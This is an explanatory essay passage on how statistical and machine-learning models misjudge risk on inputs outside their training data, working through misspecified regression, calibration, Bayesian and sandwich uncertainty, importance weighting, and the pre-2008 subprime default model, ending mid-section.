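# How learned models misjudge risk outside their training data

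## What it means to misjudge risk outside the training data

A learned model is a program that makes predictions using internal numbers that a computer has fitted to past examples. Doctors use such models to estimate a patient's chance of dying, and banks use them to estimate a borrower's chance of default. The fit reflects only those past examples, but the model will return an estimate for almost any input in the right format, including inputs unlike anything in its data. Research on how models handle such inputs goes by several names, including distributional shift, dataset shift and out-of-distribution generalisation.

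A hypothetical hospital uses a model trained only on records of mild pneumonia. A doctor enters the readings of a patient whose blood oxygen is far below the lowest value in those records, and the model predicts a 4% risk of death within a month. Suppose half of all patients in this condition die. The doctor can't tell from the screen that the 4% is less reliable than a prediction for a mild case, and the hospital has no record of a similar patient to check it against.

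### Inputs that the data do not cover

Statisticians treat training examples as draws from a probability distribution P, called the training distribution. Each draw is a pair: an input x (the patient's readings) and an outcome y (death or survival). The usual assumption is that the draws are independent and all come from the same unknown P (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). P has two parts: P(x), how often each kind of input turns up, and P(y|x), how likely each outcome is for a given input. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is rare or absent under the training distribution.

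Someone has to choose how rare an input must be to count as out-of-distribution (OOD), and the choice gets harder as the number of measurements grows. An image has so many pixel values that a new image almost never lies between the training images, even when all of them come from the same camera; *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) concludes that only the training examples themselves are indisputably in-distribution. Researchers also disagree about what has to be new. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on detecting OOD inputs looks for new categories, such as a zebra shown to a model that sorts cats from dogs, whereas for a game-playing system any change of environment may count. Calling an input OOD is therefore of little use without saying in what respect and by how much. The pneumonia patient, for example, is far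 from the training data in blood oxygen but may be typical in age and weight.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between input and outcome, P(y|x), stays the same. The hospital starts to admit sicker patients, but a patient with given readings is as likely to die as before. Under a *change in the relation*, the same input leads to a different distribution of outcomes, as when a new antibiotic halves the deaths among patients with identical readings. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) call this second change concept shift, but only when P(x) stays the same. "Change in the relation" also covers cases where both P(x) and P(y|x) change, which they considered impossible to solve at the time. They also found an earlier definition of covariate shift that describes the opposite situation,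 with P(y|x) changing, so readers have to check what each paper means by the term.

Telling the two changes apart takes data from the new situation, and even that is sometimes not enough. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that where new inputs fall outside the range of the old ones, the training distribution does not determine P(y|x). The usual measure of concept shift averages the difference between the old and new relations over the inputs. Where there is no old relation to compare, this measure has no definite value and cannot be estimated from any sample. (Their own remedy compares new inputs mainly with nearby old ones.) The mild records therefore cannot show whether severe patients follow the same relation as mild ones. The model still returns a number, which comes from its inductive bias, meaning whatever in a model's form and training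 determines its predictions where the data do not.

A model can misjudge risk because it is *misspecified*, meaning that its family of candidate formulas has no member equal to the true process. Straight lines are misspecified for a risk that curves upward, and more data only bring the fit closer to the best of the wrong lines (statisticians call its parameters pseudo-true). The choice of family also affects how certain the answer looks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a model that must draw a rectangle around the positive examples. If the sides have to run parallel to the axes, every rectangle that fits the data gives the same answer on two of three new points. If tilted rectangles are allowed, those that fit give conflicting answers on all three. The data are the same in both cases, so the earlier certainty came from not allowing tilted rectangles. A very flexible family,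 such as large neural networks, mostly avoids misspecification, but many of its members fit the data, and where examples are sparse the data do little to narrow them down.

### Risk, and two kinds of uncertainty

The *risk of an action* is the probability that it causes harm or, where the size of the harm also varies, its expected harm, which is the sum of each possible loss times its probability. A loan with a 2% chance of losing £10,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing £1 million has an expected harm of £200 + £1,000 = £1,200. A model whose data contain no million-pound loss will estimate about £200. In learning theory, "risk" instead means a model's average prediction error over the data distribution. A model can have a very low average error and still misjudge the expected harm of an action that is rare in its data.

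*Irreducible* (or aleatoric) uncertainty comes from chance in the process, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may give 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would settle the second. A single probability doesn't show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. If every bias of a coin is equally plausible, the average chance of heads is one half, the same as for a coin known to be fair. Similarly, a model can state a 50% risk of death because half of thousands of similar patients died, or without having data on any similar patients.

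*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample to the common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. All training examples come from region 0, where the outcome is a fair coin flip. In region 1, the outcome equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1, that has no influence on region 0. Predicting region 1 therefore involves one bit of uncertainty, which a single example from region 1 would remove but no number of examples from region 0 would reduce. The paper is a single-author preprint, but this proof is short and easy to check. Young also shows that when a small fraction of the training data does come from region 1, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to one over that fraction. If one patient in 10,000 is severe, a model trained on a thousand records learns almost nothing about severe patients.

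Epistemic uncertainty is therefore better defined as uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced by more or better data. Outside the training range, reducing it usually takes better data. Some researchers would drop the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" altogether. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) blames the distinction for much confusion and proposes starting from the decision at hand, then asking which part of the uncertainty further data would reduce. That proposal also requires an explicit account of where the data come from, which is the point of Young's example.

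### Scoring stated probabilities

A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk of a complication, about 20% have that complication.

| Forecast | Patients | Complications | Observed frequency | Gap | Squared errors, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0 | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.20 | 3 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.40 |

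The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a complication counted as 1 and its absence as 0. Here it is (0.80 + 1.40) / 10 = 0.22, and lower is better. The expected calibration error sorts forecasts into bins of similar probability, takes the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. (With five patients per bin, a gap of this size could easily be luck.)

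The two scores can rank models differently. Four of the ten patients had a complication, so a model that returned 40% for everyone would have a calibration error of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than before, because the model would no longer separate high-risk from low-risk patients.

The 80% forecasts are *overconfident*, meaning that they are right less often than their stated probability implies, and they overstate the danger. A forecast of a 2% risk of death for a group in which half the patients die is also overconfident, but it understates the danger. Overconfidence alone therefore does not show whether a model makes actions look safer or more dangerous than they are.

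Calibration is averaged over a distribution, so it can hide a large error in a small group. Suppose the hospital treats 10,000 patients, 9,900 mild and 100 severe, and a crude model predicts a 2% risk of death within a month for every one. If 150 of the mild patients and 50 of the severe ones die in that month, the overall death rate is exactly 2% and the expected calibration error is zero. Yet the true risk for the severe patients is 50%, twenty-five times the prediction. A slight overestimate for the mild patients cancels this error, but even without the cancellation, a gap of 48 percentage points on 1% of the patients would move the overall figure by less than half a point.

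If the hospital uses the same model on a ward where half the patients are severe cases, about 26% of patients there die, but the model still predicts 2%. This is covariate shift if the records include severity, because a severe patient is no more likely to die than before. If the hospital never recorded severity, the relation between records and deaths has changed, because patients with identical records now die more often. In either case, a good calibration score from the old wards doesn't show that the model is calibrated on the new one, so researchers also test calibration on data they have deliberately shifted.

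Intervals have the same weakness. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish a guarantee that holds on average over all inputs (marginal coverage) from one that holds at each particular input (conditional coverage). They remark that a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case.

### A wrong estimate, a narrow interval, a missing warning

The hospital's answer about the severe patient can fail in three ways:

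- The estimate is wrong: 4% where the truth is 50%.
- The interval, the range in which the model places the true risk, is too narrow to contain the truth: 3% to 5%.
- The output carries no signal that the input is unfamiliar.

Any of these failures can occur without the others. An estimate of 4% with an interval from 0% to 70% is just as wrong, but a doctor who sees that interval has a reason to order more tests. An estimate of 49% with an interval from 48.5% to 49.5% is nearly right, but the interval still excludes the true risk. An alarm for oxygen readings below the recorded minimum would flag the unfamiliar input but would not correct the estimate or the interval.

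Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that high uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different properties, so a wide interval is not a reliable sign of an unfamiliar input. A patient much like those in the training data may still have even odds of survival. The paper makes the same criticism of methods that measure how far an input lies from the training data in a model's internal representation, because a distant input may still be in-distribution. A model can also give a wrong answer on a familiar kind of input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs from the test set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, that a classifier got wrong with stated confidences of 83% and 88%.

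An error can also be large without being *systematic*, meaning predictable in direction before anyone sees the outcome. A model that underestimates risk by two percentage points in every hospital makes small, systematic errors, and adding two points corrects them. If another model errs by up to thirty points, upward as often as downward and with no pattern, a constant correction is useless, though wider intervals would help. The 46-point error on the pneumonia patient is large, but calling it systematic requires a reason to expect underestimates for severe patients generally, such as the medical knowledge that risk climbs steeply once oxygen falls below a certain level. By Chen and Xia's argument, the mild records cannot provide that reason. A claim about the direction of errors outside the data always depends on some knowledge of the world there, as well as on the form of the model.

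### The problem as posed in 2016

Within AI safety, the usual reference for this problem is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes five ways a machine-learning system could cause accidents. One is a lack of robustness to distributional shift. The paper places this among the failures that can occur even when the designer has given the system the correct objective, because the data are inadequate or the model is not expressive enough.

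"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a model that is trained on a distribution p₀ and deployed on a possibly different distribution p\*, for which developers have few or no labelled examples. The model should often perform well on p\*, and its failures should be detectable so that it can fall back on cautious actions or ask a human. The paper's examples include a cleaning robot that uses harsh factory methods in an office, and an agent that overloads a power grid because it wrongly infers, with high confidence, that a region is short of electricity. The evidence was thin at that stage. The paper supported its claim that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings are often confidently wrong on noisy ones by citing what some of its authors had seen in their own work.

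Amodei and colleagues doubted the standard correction for covariate shift, which reweights each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x) so that the training data match the new situation. On the hospital's new ward, each of the 100 severe records would count about fifty times. The corrected estimate would then depend heavily on those 100 patients, and if there were no severe records, there would be nothing to reweight. Amodei and colleagues also called the covariate-shift assumption "untestable" and warned that it could lead to silent failures. They thought more expressive models would help only partly. Even a family containing every possible computer program can be misspecified in practice, because a finite amount of data only allows learning among programs up to a certain length.

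### Four questions for each case

Straight lines, storm forecasts and language-model agents have little in common as machinery, but the same four questions apply to all of them:

1. What did the training data cover?
2. What lay outside, in what respect and how far?
3. Which way did the estimate err, towards too little risk or too much?
4. Did the stated uncertainty widen, and by enough to contain the truth?

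## A straight line fitted to a curved risk

The energy of a moving van grows with the square of its speed, so a collision at 90 km/h releases nine times as much energy as one at 30 km/h. Suppose a delivery company wants to predict the harm from collisions but has records only of slow ones. Let x be the speed in units of 30 km/h, let the true average harm be x² in suitable units, and suppose the recorded speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An analyst fits a straight line to the records and uses it to predict the harm at 90 km/h, where x = 3.

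The least-squares line has the smallest average squared gap between line and data. Its slope is the covariance of speed and harm divided by the variance of speed. When x is uniform on 0 to 1, the averages of x, x² and x³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so with unlimited data:

slope = (1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3) / (1/3 − 1/4) = (1/12) / (1/12) = 1

The line also passes through the point of averages, (1/2, 1/3), which makes the intercept −1/6. The best line is x − 1/6.

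This line fits fairly well within the range of the records. It is about 0.08 too high in the middle of the range and 0.17 too low at either end, and it accounts for 94% of the variation in average harm. At x = 3, however, it predicts an average harm of 2.83, when the true value is 9.

### The interval around the wrong answer

Real records would scatter around the curve. Give that noise a standard deviation of 0.1 and the company 10,000 records. The textbook standard error for the height of a fitted line at x is

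s × √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / (n × Var(x)))

where n is the number of records, x̄ is the average speed, and s is the standard deviation of the residuals (the gaps between the records and the line). Here s² is the noise variance, 0.01, plus the line's average squared misfit, 1/180. That makes s about 0.125, and the curvature passes for extra noise. At x = 3 the standard error comes to 0.125 × √76 / 100 = 0.011, so the usual 95% interval for the average harm is 2.83 ± 0.02. The true value lies more than 500 standard errors above the estimate.

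This interval widens outside the data, from ±0.0024 at x = 0.5 to almost nine times that at x = 3. But its width grows roughly in proportion to the distance from the middle of the data, while the error grows with the square of that distance. A bigger sample makes the interval more misleading, because it narrows the interval without reducing the error. At x = 3, the interval would be about ±0.21 with 100 records and about ±0.002 with a million, but the line would miss by about 6.17 in both cases. Even an interval for the harm in a single collision, which also allows for the scatter, is only 2.83 ± 0.25.

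The analyst could have found the curve by adding an x² term to the formula. The term's estimated coefficient is about 75 standard errors from zero, and the new formula predicts 9 ± 0.16 at x = 3. This interval is nearly eight times as wide as the straight line's, even though the new formula is the correct one. Data from 0 to 1 leave a very small uncertainty in the curvature, but even a small error in the curvature greatly changes the prediction at x = 3. The straight-line formula fixes the curvature at zero, so its interval doesn't include this uncertainty.

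That repair relies on the true harm being exactly quadratic. If the true harm is x³ instead, the best quadratic on 0 to 1 is 1.5x² − 0.6x + 0.05, which is never off by more than 0.05 within the records. At x = 3, however, it predicts 11.75, while the true harm is 27. Even if a model is flexible enough to fit any curve inside the data, its predictions beyond x = 1 depend on its inductive bias.

### Which way the line errs

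If the harm is instead √x, which climbs quickly at first and then more slowly, the same recorded speeds give an average harm of 2/3 and an average x√x of 2/5. The slope is then 12 × (2/5 − 1/3) = 0.8, and the best line is 0.8x + 0.267. At x = 4 this line gives 3.47 and the true harm is 2, so the same method on the same range of inputs now overstates the danger.

In both examples, whether the line is too high or too low beyond the data depends on which way the curve bends, and this holds generally. Let g(x) be the true harm minus the prediction of the least-squares line. Over the training inputs, g averages zero and is uncorrelated with x, so g(x) × (x − c) also averages zero for any c. If g changed sign only once, at some speed c, that product would have the same sign everywhere and could not average zero, so g must change sign at least twice. A curve that bends upwards throughout crosses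 a straight line at most twice, lying below it between the crossings and above it on either side. Both crossings therefore fall within the data (for x² they are at 0.21 and 0.79), and the line is too low everywhere beyond the data. If the curve bends downwards throughout, the line is too high everywhere beyond the data. This is true even if the training inputs are not uniform.

The argument that the line underestimates harm at higher speeds assumes that the true curve bends upward throughout. Suppose instead that a van is a total loss at x = 1, so faster collisions do no further damage and the true harm stays at 1. The line's prediction of 2.83 at x = 3 is then an overestimate. The company's records would be the same either way, because they all come from speeds below 1. The residuals can reveal an upward bend within that range, but only physics or experience of fast collisions can show that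 it continues. A probability of harm, unlike the size of a harm, cannot exceed 1, so its upward bend must stop somewhere.

### The parameter that the fit converges to

Least squares is a special case of maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked what this method converges to when no choice of parameters gives the true process. His answer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If p(y|x) is the true density of outcomes and q(y|x) is the model's, the divergence on the training distribution is the average of

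log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)

over draws from that distribution. It is zero only if the model matches the truth there. As the sample grows, maximum likelihood settles on the parameter value, usually written θ\*, that makes this average as small as possible. This is the pseudo-true parameter. For a line with normal noise of fixed standard deviation σ, the divergence works out as the average squared gap between the true harm and the line, divided by 2σ² (plus a constant if σ is not the true noise level). Minimising it gives x − 1/6 again.

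The limit is well defined, but White adds that the estimate may or may not be consistent (that is, converge to the true value) for the particular quantity someone cares about. The line fitted to the van's data shows both cases. Its average over the recorded speeds converges to the true average harm, 1/3, but its value at x = 3 converges to 2.83, which is not the true harm at that speed. White also credits Berk and Huber with independently raising the question of convergence in the 1960s.

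Because the training distribution does the averaging, the best line depends on which speeds the company happened to record, even though the law x² never changes:

| Recorded speeds, evenly spread | Best line | Estimate at x = 3 (truth 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5x − 0.04 | 1.46 |
| 0 to 1 | x − 0.17 | 2.83 |
| 0 to 2 | 2x − 0.67 | 5.33 |
| 1 to 2 | 3x − 2.17 | 6.83 |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 6x − 8.92 | 9.08 |

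If harm were really a linear function of speed, every row would show the same formula. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) proposes calling a model misspecified when the quantity it estimates depends on the distribution of the inputs. This definition suggests a check that needs no data from outside the range, which is to fit the company's line separately to the slower and faster halves of its records. The slopes are 0.5 and 1.5, whereas a correct model would have the same slope in both halves. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) points out that statisticians commonly treat the inputs as fixed and ignore their distribution, which is harmless if the model is correct but "perilous" if it is misspecified. When an agent's actions determine the inputs, a misspecified model's best fit also depends on how the agent behaves.

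### The sandwich covariance

White's paper also shows that the standard tests are invalid under misspecification, and it supplies replacements. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a maximum-likelihood estimate assumes that two matrices are equal. The first, A, measures how sharply the average log-likelihood falls as the parameters move away from θ\*. The second, B, measures how much individual records disagree about which way the parameters should move. In a correct model A = B, and the covariance of the estimate is A⁻¹/n. In a misspecified one they generally differ, and the covariance is

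A⁻¹ B A⁻¹ / n

Statisticians call this the sandwich because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹. For a fitted line, the practical change is small. The usual formula pools all the residuals into one variance, whereas the sandwich uses each record's squared residual together with that record's x.

In the van example, the line fits worst at the two ends of the range, where a record also has the most leverage over the slope. The sandwich estimator accounts for this, which raises the standard error at x = 3 from 0.0109 to 0.0119 and widens the interval from 2.83 ± 0.021 to 2.83 ± 0.023.

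In other data the correction is much larger. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) fitted a linear model of homelessness to 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. For the percentage of industrial buildings, the sandwich standard error was 1.8 times the usual one, and the ratio of coefficient to standard error fell from a convincing 2.8 to 1.5. For median income, the sandwich standard error was more than 40% smaller than the usual one. They show that in theory the two can differ by any factor in either direction. Many statisticians know the sandwich as a remedy for noise whose size varies with x, but the paper also stresses a point that textbooks tend to omit, that it is equally valid when the true relation is curved. Even without noise, curvature makes the fitted line vary from sample to sample, because each sample's speeds fall in slightly different places along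 the curve.

None of this moves the interval towards 9, because a standard error describes how far the fitted line would shift if the company drew another 10,000 records from the same distribution. Those records would also lie between 0 and 1, and the line would again be close to x − 1/6. The gap at x = 3 would be about 6.17 in nearly every such sample, so it doesn't show up in any measure of variation between samples. The sandwich gives a valid interval for the height of the best line at x = 3, but not for the height of the curve, which is what the company wanted to know.

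The statistician David Freedman objected to the sandwich on related grounds in his chapter *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”*, in a 2009 volume edited by Collier, Sekhon and Stark. He argued that the sandwich adds little when a model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. When the model is badly wrong, he argued, the sandwich may fix the variance but ignores the bias, and the parameter is probably meaningless except as a description of the data. Buja and colleagues are more hopeful because they treat the best line as a legitimate summary of a curved relation. Their reading is reasonable between 0 and 1, where x − 1/6 describes how harm rises with speed over the recorded collisions. Freedman's objection is hard to answer at x = 3, because there are no recorded collisions there for the line to summarise.

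### Bayesian posteriors go to the same place

A Bayesian analyst assigns each candidate line a prior probability, then multiplies it by the probability of the data given that line. The resulting posterior spreads probability over many lines, so it might seem better able to represent uncertainty at x = 3.

The data quickly remove that doubt. A line that passes through the same middle point as the best line but is 10% steeper fits the records slightly worse. If the model sets the noise at its true standard deviation of 0.1, the steeper line's log-likelihood is lower by an average of 0.042 per record, which adds up to 417 over 10,000 records. If the prior gave both lines equal weight, the odds on the steeper one are then roughly 1 in 10¹⁸¹, and even that line would predict only 3.08 at x = 3. A line through the same middle point would need a slope of about 3.5 to reach 9 there, and it would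 fit the records between 0 and 1 far worse.

Berk proved in 1966 that posteriors concentrate on the pseudo-true parameter in this way. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that in large samples the posterior is approximately a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, as it would be for a correct model. But its covariance is A⁻¹/n, without the sandwich correction, so a credible set (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) is centred correctly but generally has the wrong width.

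*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) gives an example with a very simple model. The model assumes that the observations are normal with unknown mean and a variance of 1, while the true variance is σ². Its 95% credible interval has a half-width of 1.96/√n regardless of the data, when it should be 1.96σ/√n. If the true standard deviation is 2, the interval contains the true mean about 67% of the time, and if it is 10, about 16%. If it is 0.5, the interval is wider than it needs to be and almost never misses the true mean. The paper concludes more generally that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the advertised level.

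For the van line with its noise level set at 0.1, the 95% credible interval at x = 3 is 2.83 ± 0.017. Over repeated samples, it would contain the best line's value about 85% of the time and would never contain the true harm. Statisticians have proposed several ways to fix the first failure, coverage of 85% instead of 95%. One family of methods raises the likelihood to a power, called the learning rate, to make the posterior wider or narrower. *Variational bagging* (2025) uses resampled data sets to make uncertainty estimates more robust. A perfect repair would widen the interval from ±0.017 to ±0.023.

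Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, argue that much of machine learning has the same blind spot. Researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as doubt about a model's parameters, which leaves out doubt about whether the model family contains the truth. Ensembles have the same problem when every member comes from the same family. If the company fitted a hundred lines, each to its own random resample of the records, their values at x = 3 would have a standard deviation of about 0.012. This matches the sandwich estimate of 0.0119 because, as Buja and colleagues show, the sandwich is a limiting case of this resampling procedure. The hundred fits agree closely because they are all straight lines. Kato and colleagues rely on thought experiments and a reading of the literature, so their paper does not show how often this causes harm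 in practice. In one thought experiment, a car reaches a fork in the road. A model that can only express a single bell-shaped prediction averages the left and right branches and steers between them, and no estimate of parameter uncertainty would reveal the mistake.

### Reweighting the records

Importance weighting changes which straight line fits best, but no straight line can match the curve. Suppose the company moves its vans to routes where collision speeds are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The analyst refits the line, giving each record in that range a weight of 2 and each slower record a weight of 0. The new line is 1.5x − 0.54, and its average squared error on the new routes is one sixteenth of the old line's.

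As on the hospital's new ward, each record's weight is the density ratio, w(x) = p\*(x)/p(x), with p\* now describing the new routes (the target). The method works because of a cancellation. Averaging w(x) times the squared error over the training distribution means adding up

p(x) × [p\*(x)/p(x)] × error²

over all x. The p(x) cancels, which leaves the average error over the target distribution. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that these are the best possible weights in large samples if the model is misspecified. If the model is correct, equal weights are best, because the same parameters are right everywhere and uneven weights only waste data. For samples of moderate size the best choice lies somewhere in between. One way to get there, described in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine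 Learning* (2024), is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, which flattens them.

The cancellation works only if p(x) is above zero wherever p\*(x) is. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) state this condition formally. The target distribution must be absolutely continuous with respect to the training distribution, which means that any region with zero probability in training must also have zero probability in the target. If the new routes have speeds between 2.5 and 3.5, the company's data fail the condition. The last row of the table gives the line the analyst would want, but the company has no data at those speeds to reweight, like a hospital with no severe cases on file.

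Even a little overlap can greatly improve the weighted estimate. Suppose one record in a thousand, or about ten of the 10,000, comes from speeds between 2.5 and 3.5. An unweighted line gives 3.29 at x = 3, slightly better than before. Weighting counts each of the ten fast records a thousand times and ignores the slow ones, which gives an estimate of about 9.1, give or take 0.1. The estimate is this precise only because the noise is small. If the noise had a standard deviation of 5, the same ten records would give an interval of about ±3. Large weights generally have this problem, and *Stratified Learning* (2021) cites earlier theoretical work showing that they can make predictions unreliable.

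Researchers have disagreed about how much reweighting matters for more flexible models. *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022) reports a simulation with 200 training inputs centred on 0.8 and 200 test inputs centred on 0. Weights helped a quadratic model, which could not represent the true function, but not a cubic model, which could. Several studies of large neural networks had also suggested that weighting makes little difference. Gogolashvili and colleagues reply that most of this work assumes the model family contains the true function, which even a flexible family may not. For instance, a family of smooth functions does not contain a risk that jumps at a threshold. For kernel ridge regression, which can fit straight lines or very flexible curves depending on its settings, they prove that the fit converges to the best approximation on whichever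 distribution the weights define. Without weights, that is the training distribution.

### A family that is nearly right everywhere

No straight line comes close to x² over a long range, so the line may seem an unfair test. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows that least squares can also fail outside the training data when the family of formulas includes one close to the truth at every speed.

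Their setting has two quantities. The first, ε, is the largest error that the family's best member makes at any input. The second, C, is the largest value of the density ratio p\*(x)/p(x), so C = 100 means that some kind of input is a hundred times as common in the target as in training. Under these assumptions the average squared error of least squares on the target is at most of the order

C × ε² + C × log(|F|/δ) / n

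where |F| is the number of formulas in the family and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. More data shrink the second term. The first stays, although the family contains a formula whose squared error never exceeds ε². Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification, and they prove that in the worst case it really happens.

The construction needs only two formulas. Suppose 1% of the company's recorded collisions happened at motorway speeds, and at a new depot all collisions will, so that C = 100. An "even" formula is wrong by 0.05 at every speed. A "lopsided" formula is exactly right at low speeds and wrong by just under 0.5 on the motorway. On the training records, the even formula has an average squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, and the lopsided one has slightly less than 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, so least squares chooses the lopsided formula, however many records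 there are. At the new depot its squared error is about 0.25, roughly a hundred times the even formula's. The theorem doesn't fix the direction of the error, so the lopsided formula's motorway predictions could be too high or too low.

Reweighting would solve this, but it requires knowing the target distribution, or at least having a sample of inputs from it. Amortila and colleagues want a method that works without any such knowledge. Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares formulas in pairs and ignores every record on which the two nearly agree. For a candidate f and a rival g, it averages

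(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²

over the training records, setting the term to zero wherever f and g differ by less than a threshold τ. Each candidate's score is its result against its most damaging rival, and the method picks the candidate with the lowest score. With τ = 3ε = 0.15, the two formulas in the example nearly agree at low speeds, so those records drop out and the lopsided formula loses the advantage it had there. On the motorway records that remain, its squared error is 0.25 against 0.0025, and the even formula wins.

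The method's squared error on the target is at most 17ε² plus a term that shrinks with more data. For ε = 0.05 the limit is 0.0425, well under the 0.25 that least squares can reach. The guarantee improves on the worst case for least squares only when C is above 17. Amortila and colleagues can reduce the factor from 17 to 10, but convergence is then slower. So far this is a theoretical result. The procedure's inventors acknowledge that it does not appear to be computationally tractable, and they leave to future work how common misspecification amplification is in practice.

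The guarantee also assumes that some member of the family is within ε of the truth everywhere, including where data are rare. For straight lines and x², the smallest possible ε is 0.125 on the range 0 to 1, but 1.125 on the range 0 to 3. An analyst with records from the first range can estimate the first figure but has to assume the second, because it depends on how harm varies at speeds nobody has recorded. Amortila and colleagues show that if the family is close to the truth only on average over the training distribution, no method that returns a member of the family can avoid amplification.

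Even a family that contains the true formula is not enough when the data don't cover the target. Suppose a family has two formulas for harm, one of which is exactly true, so that ε = 0. The first is x² at all speeds, and the second is x² up to x = 1 and a constant 1 after that. At x = 3, the first gives 9 and the second gives 1, but they make identical predictions for every record between 0 and 1. With only those records, least squares cannot separate the formulas, and disagreement-based regression has nothing left to compare after dropping the records on which they agree. The density ratio C is infinite for any target beyond x = 1, so the bound does not apply.

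## Loan-default and heart-disease scores used on new populations

Two well-known kinds of risk score failed because the relation between their inputs and the outcome had changed, even though the people they scored had ordinary credit scores, blood pressures and ages. American mortgage models predicted too few defaults before the 2008 financial crisis, while a standard American heart-disease score predicted too many heart attacks and strokes. In the van example, the relation between speed and harm stayed the same, and the straight line failed because the new speeds were outside the range of the records. The curvature argument that gave the sign of the line's error does not apply to these scores, because whether they predict too much or too little risk depends on which way the relation moved.

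### Subprime mortgages before 2008

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with a recent history of credit trouble. In securitisation, the lender sells such loans to investors, who then bear the loss if the borrowers default. Lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) examined how this growth affected a model that predicts loan defaults.

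They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, to 267,511 subprime loans from 1997 to 2000. The inputs included the borrower's credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the home, the interest rate, and whether the borrower had documented income and assets. The outcome was default within 24 months. They then froze the coefficients and applied the model to loans from the next six years. Subtracting their average errors from the actual default rates gives the model's predictions:

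| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Predicted ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 0.75 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 0.67 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 0.58 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 0.44 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 0.30 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 0.23 |

The prediction halved between 2001 and 2004, partly because the average credit score rose from 611 to 639, but actual defaults fell only slightly. By 2006 the model was missing more than three defaults in four. (The true figure for that year is probably worse, because the data end in May 2008, before some of the loans were 24 months old.)

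The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and large loans relative to the value of the home. Among 2006 loans, the error was about a third smaller for borrowers with credit scores 70 points higher. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, it underpredicted defaults on 2006 loans by 20 percentage points for borrowers with little or no documentation and by 10 points for those with full documentation. The two groups' errors were nearly equal for 2001 and 2002 loans.

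As a control, they fitted the model to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 and used it to predict defaults on similar loans from 1999. The average error was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A similar test for 2000 gave almost the same result. The method could therefore predict a later year's defaults as long as lenders kept working the same way.

The model's output gave no sign of the change. With so many loans, sampling error in the average prediction would be a few tenths of a percentage point at most, but the actual error for 2006 was 25 points. A check for unusual applicants would rarely have flagged anyone either, because the average credit score in 2006 was within half a standard deviation of the training average.

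When a bank pools mortgages, some investors agree to absorb the first losses, which gives those who hold the top-rated (AAA) part a separate safety margin. If rating agencies had foreseen the extra defaults, this margin should have been larger in pools where the model's errors were largest. In pools of 2005 and 2006 loans, Rajan and colleagues found at most a weak relation between the margin and the errors.

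### What lenders stopped finding out

Their explanation starts with "soft information", their term for anything relevant to default that a lender can learn but can't easily prove to someone else. For example, a loan officer may discover in an interview that an applicant is likely to lose her job, or that an appraiser has inflated the value of a house.

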